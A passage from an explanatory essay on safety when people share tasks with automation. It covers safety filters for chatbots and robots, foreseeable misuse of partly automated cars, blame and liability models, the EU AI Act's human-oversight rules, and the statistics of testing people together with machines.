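After the filter was switched off, both groups that had used one drove slower laps, while the unassisted group continued to improve. The differences were not significant, but Oh and colleagues consider overreliance a possible explanation. The study also can't show whether real drivers would take more risks with a filter, because nobody in a simulator can get hurt.

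### Filters for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending safety filters to AI systems that act through language. In their example, a child home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to start by getting a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal one and put it in the microwave. A filter would check how the child might act on the answer, detect the danger, and change the wording to ask for a microwave-safe bowl.

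The chatbot's filter has the same parts as a robot's. The chatbot's next message is the action, the fallback policy is a way of replying that only tries to avoid harm, and a simulated adversary plays the child and looks for the most dangerous response. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a conversation that starts in a situation the monitor classifies as safe will stay safe whatever the person does within set limits, provided the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work.

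That condition is hard to meet in a conversation, because a chatbot's monitor would have to learn what people do with advice, while a robot's can use the laws of motion. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare disasters. Their paper proposes a filter but does not test a working one. In one example, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, identifies the possible danger in a conversation about popcorn, but they treat this as anecdotal.

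The limits on what the person might do are at least as hard to set. If the child might do anything, almost no advice about cooking would pass the filter. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could rule out reckless behaviour, such as a harmful action by someone who knows the consequences. This would make the chatbot more useful, but it assumes that people who know about a danger will avoid it, and the San Antonio driver went back to his screen even after two warnings.

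## Foreseeable misuse, responsibility and testing with people

The San Antonio driver who went back to his screen after two warnings was using his car in a way Ford did not intend. But Ford had installed a camera to detect drivers who look away, so it must have expected some of them to do it. Engineers and lawyers call this reasonably foreseeable misuse. The term covers use that the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour, even if the user means no harm.

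### A driver who watches his phone

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from human behaviour the maker could reasonably foresee. The intended purpose depends on what the maker says in its instructions, technical documents and advertising (*Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Suppose a partly automated car has steered its owner to work for six months without incident, and he now watches videos on his phone on the way. The manual forbids this, so it is not the intended use, though a maker whose commercials show a driver with her eyes closed would find that harder to argue. The misuse is clearly foreseeable, because studies on real roads have found that drivers handle their phones more when the automation is on.

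Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so it depends on what the driver knows. If he watches videos because six months without an incident have convinced him that the car can manage alone, he may be careless but not reckless. If the car nearly hit a parked truck last week and he still watches them, he is probably reckless. The maker could have foreseen his behaviour in both cases, so misuse can be both reckless and foreseeable.

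"Human error" is a looser term that covers both a driver who presses the accelerator when he means to brake and our driver, who is watching his phone on purpose and has misjudged the risk. Better pedals might help the first driver but would not help the second, so an investigator who writes only "human error" has not told the designer what to change.

In the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the hardest word to apply is "reasonably". The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, lists the phrase among the core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines unclearly. If one driver in 100 watches videos, that is 10,000 drivers in a fleet of a million cars, even though a maker might call the behaviour unusual. It seems more sensible to judge a kind of misuse by how many people will do it and how badly it could end than by whether most people do it.

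### Designing for what people will do

A carmaker that knows some drivers will watch their phones can treat this as a condition of use, like rain or worn tyres. The design then has to cope with it, whether or not the drivers ought to behave better. The maker is also better placed to act than any one driver, because it can see patterns across the whole fleet, while each driver sees only his own clean record, and it can change the software in every car with one update.

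Telling drivers about their duties may not be enough. Victor and colleagues, whose 2018 study the NTSB cites, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. Twenty-one of them hit an obstacle while looking straight at it, and neither reminders to supervise nor instructions about the car's limits prevented this.

The reply is that drivers will take less care if someone else answers for the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard, and in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser expect that people may develop it as they get used to automated cars. Releasing drivers from their duty would also be dangerous because the driver may be the only one who can prevent a crash when partial automation fails silently. And careful drivers would have to pay for monitoring they don't need and put up with its alarms.

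These are good reasons to keep the driver's duty, but they don't excuse the maker. A law can require carmakers to install a monitor that detects phone use and still fine a driver who defeats it. The two duties conflict only when a fixed amount of blame or damages is divided between maker and driver, because the maker's share then reduces the driver's.

### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person is blamed despite having had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and its maker.

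Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the crash in Tempe but did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have looked at the road, so she had more control than the term suggests, though the managers who rarely checked on operators had some control too. The idea would better fit any 737 MAX crews blamed for responding slowly, because Boeing had never tested pilots with the alarms those crews faced.

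The claim that human error causes about 94 per cent of crashes, which companies and officials have often repeated, encourages this kind of blame. The figure comes from a NHTSA survey of 5,470 US crashes between 2005 and 2007, in which investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", the last event in the chain that led to it. They attributed that reason to a driver in about 94 per cent of cases. NHTSA warned in its 2015 summary that the critical reason was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, publicly criticised the use of the figure.

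The San Antonio crash, for example, depended on the stopped Honda and the design of the Ford's cruise control as well as on the driver. An investigator who has to name the last event will name the driver, although changing the cruise control might also have saved a life.

The statistic does show that drivers often have the last chance to avoid a crash, so a machine that never gets distracted could prevent some crashes. But automation would not necessarily prevent 94 per cent of them, because the machine can make its own errors and partial automation still depends on the driver.

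### Liability and attention

Courts can make the driver or the maker pay for an accident, and the prospect of paying may change how both behave. Under strict liability, a party pays for any damage it causes, while under fault-based liability it pays only if it also failed to take the care the law required.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, ask how the law should divide liability when people stop paying attention. In their example, a company can build a car with low or high autonomy, and the user must act whenever the automation can't handle a situation. The effort of acting is set at 40. The less often she has to act, the less attentive she is, and the more harm she does when she acts.

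| | How often she must act | Average harm when she acts | Development cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low autonomy | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High autonomy | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The last row comes to $0.2 \times (40 + 30) + 25 = 39$, so society does best if everyone has the high-autonomy car. But a quarter of users are naive and do not expect their inattention to cause harm. They will pay only for the effort they save, which is worth 16 with the low-autonomy car and 32 with the high-autonomy car.

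If users bear all the harm, the company earns more from the low version. If the company bears all the harm and sells to everyone, it loses 1 on the low version and earns 1 on the high one, so liability gives it a reason to build the better car. However, it can instead raise the price and sell only to the three quarters of users who understand their own limits. These users would pay 42 for the high version because the company now covers their accidents, which raises the company's profit from 1 to 2.

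Obidzinski and Oytana do not take the example further, but by the same arithmetic the company would make even more profit by selling the low version. The users who know their limits would pay 26 for it, giving the company a profit of 5.5. The total cost to society would then be 44.5, compared with 41 if the company paid nothing, because a quarter of users would have no automation. These numbers are invented, and the company has no competitors to keep its prices down. The example shows only that making the company pay can improve the machine and still leave society worse off.

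In a second version of the model, the user chooses how attentive to be. Let $q$ be the probability that the machine needs her, $s$ her share of the liability and $H(m)$ the average harm at attention level $m$. She increases her attention until

$$s\,q\,\big(-H'(m)\big) = c'(m),$$

where the left side is the liability she avoids with a little more attention and the right side is the effort it takes. Raising her share from half to all of the harm doubles the left side. But if the next version of the machine needs her only a tenth as often, the left side falls to a tenth, so the two changes together leave her with a fifth of the original incentive. The law can't raise her share above the whole, while the machine can go on improving.

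Obidzinski and Oytana conclude from this version that users should bear all the liability, since the company already takes the expected harm into account through the price users will pay. But they assume that users know how inattentive they are. Our driver with the phone doesn't expect to miss anything, so a larger share of the damages would hardly change his behavior. He already risks his own life, which probably matters more to him than any bill. The model also assumes that harm occurs only when the user intervenes, so it leaves out cases where the machine fails and nobody intervenes.

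The law could make the company and the user each pay the full cost instead of dividing it between them. Di and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal economist Steven Shavell for roads with only automated cars, under which every owner in a crash pays for all the harm. If two cars collide and cause 100,000 dollars of harm, each owner pays 100,000 dollars to the state. Di and colleagues consider it somewhat unrealistic that the money would go to the state and not to the victims. Fines for phone use work on the same principle, because a driver's fine does not reduce what the maker owes.

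### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This oversight must aim to reduce risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

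The last requirement will achieve little if a maker can meet it with a warning, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent automation bias. The requirement that oversight be effective is stronger, but regulators will need a way to check it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has yet settled when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised the bias.

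The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Because technical standards were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules and changed how they apply to machines.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as managing road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
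| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products covered by its Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the machines that share physical tasks with people. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, including factory robots, to the part of Annex I that already covered cars and civil aircraft, where the AI Act leaves most requirements to other laws. The European Commission must now add rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what those rules contain. For aircraft, officials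 must take the same requirements into account when they write new rules on AI safety components.

A maker can't avoid the high-risk rules just by calling its system a convenience. The 2026 regulation excludes AI that only assists users or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. This seems the right test for partial automation in cars, which makers sell as a convenience but can kill people when it fails. However, cars come under their own legislation.

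From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The directive already requires makers to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must first remove or guard against hazards where they can, then warn users about the risks that remain. A maker that could have fitted a guard to a robot arm therefore cannot rely on a warning instead.

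Contracts may require compliance with ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, though it is not itself a law. EU law presumes that a machine meets a legal requirement if it follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised for that purpose. Besides the separation-distance rule, part 2 of ISO 10218 calls for built-in protection, such as limits on a robot's power and force (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Such limits protect a worker who reaches past the arm, whatever her reason.

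### The American approach

The United States mostly deals with foreseeable misuse after a car is on sale. Makers certify their own cars, and when the NTSB reported on the BlueCruise crashes in 2026, no federal standard required driver monitoring for partial automation. The NTSB can only recommend such a standard. NHTSA can set one, and can also seek a recall if a car has a safety defect.

NHTSA has treated misuse as a possible defect. In 2016 guidance, it warned that a design may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not guard against foreseeable distraction or error. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The following April, NHTSA reported that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and it opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's changes were adequate.

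A recall lets the regulator respond to what drivers actually do, but people may die before a pattern is clear. A rule made in advance could prevent some of those deaths, if regulators knew how to test whether drivers will stay attentive.

### Testing the person and the machine together

Tests of a machine alone can't show how people will behave around it. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by researchers who developed a method for testing people and AI together, describes a study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten past intensive-care cases, with or without help from an AI warning tool. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the tool than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading, even on cases they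 handled easily alone.

Averaging the results would have hidden this. If a tool improves performance by 60 per cent in 19 of 20 cases and worsens it by 108 per cent in the other, the average is still an improvement of about 52 per cent. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the machine performs well, performs poorly and fails. But their participants were reading records, not sharing a physical task with a machine, and ten cases are too few to show how months of reliable help affect someone's attention.

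To measure how people respond when a partly automated car fails, researchers could lend the car to 300 ordinary buyers for six months. Company engineers would be poor substitutes because they know where the automation fails. After six months, each driver would face one failure without warning, either on a closed track with a soft target or in a car with a hidden backup that prevents a collision. Drivers would have to consent beforehand to an unannounced test, which might make them more careful at first, but this effect should fade. Each driver can give only one reliable result, since anyone who has just seen the car fail will watch it more closely.

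If 30 of the 300 drivers miss the failure, the miss rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 14 per cent. Researchers can combine this with the automation's failure rate from fleet records. If the automation fails once in 10,000 hours, the car and the driver will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, with a range of once in 72,000 to once in 141,000 hours given the uncertainty about drivers. The estimate is valid only if the staged failure resembles real ones and the fleet records include failures that drivers corrected without reporting them.

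The researchers should also find out who missed the failure. A miss rate of 5 per cent could mean that every driver misses one failure in 20, or that one driver in 20 misses them all. In the second case, a test with 30 people has a 21 per cent chance of including no such driver.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose 300 trials with a robot end without an accident. If the trials are independent and each has an accident probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

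$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%.$$

So the robot could still cause an accident once in 100 trials. To get that upper limit down to one in a million, the researchers would need about three million trials without an accident.

Repeated trials with the same person are not independent. If 30 people do ten trials each, someone who always checks the robot before reaching past it contributes ten safe trials, but these are mostly evidence about one habit. Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the total number of trials by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's trials are.

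| Similarity of one person's trials (ρ) | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The last row also gives a limit on how common an unseen habit could be. If 10 per cent of all users reach past the robot without looking, a random sample of 30 people has about a 4 per cent chance of including none of them. After such a test, almost a tenth of users could still behave in a way that the researchers never observed. Giving the same 30 people another 1,000 trials would not change this, though it could show how their habits develop. The researchers would need about 300 people to lower the limit to 1 per cent.

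Few studies of learning robots have tested safety with many representative users. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that trained a robot with people's feedback and measured the effects on both. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Even if nothing went wrong with 24 people, up to about 12 per cent of users could still behave in some way that the pilot missed. The larger studies did not recruit people who represented the robots' intended users. Only four of the 20 focused on robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions.

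### Near misses

Because accidents are rare, researchers often count near misses, such as moments when two vehicles would have collided within a second or two if neither had changed speed. Near misses happen much more often, so a small study can record enough of them to compare two designs. In a virtual-reality experiment, for example, Coroiu and colleagues measured physical safety by the inverse of the time to collision, a number that rises as a crash gets closer.

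Near misses are a good substitute for injuries in comparing two designs only if they lead to injuries at about the same rate under both. Suppose partial automation cuts near misses from 1,000 to 500 a year by keeping a steady distance from the vehicle ahead, but makes drivers slower to respond to the ones that remain. If the share ending in injury rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, injuries rise from two a year to five.

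The choice of measure can also bias the count of near misses. Many systems record a near miss when the driver brakes hard or swerves, but neither Ford driver braked or steered away. If the stopped cars had moved off just in time, such a system would have recorded no near miss. Short times to collision are also misleading, because two people, or a person and a robot, must bring their hands close together quickly to hand over a tool.

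Researchers can check a near-miss measure against injury records from the same kind of machine and user, where there are enough injuries. For inattentive drivers, they could also count the seconds when the car was approaching an obstacle while the driver was looking away and doing nothing. They would then detect the danger in San Antonio even if the Honda had moved off in time.
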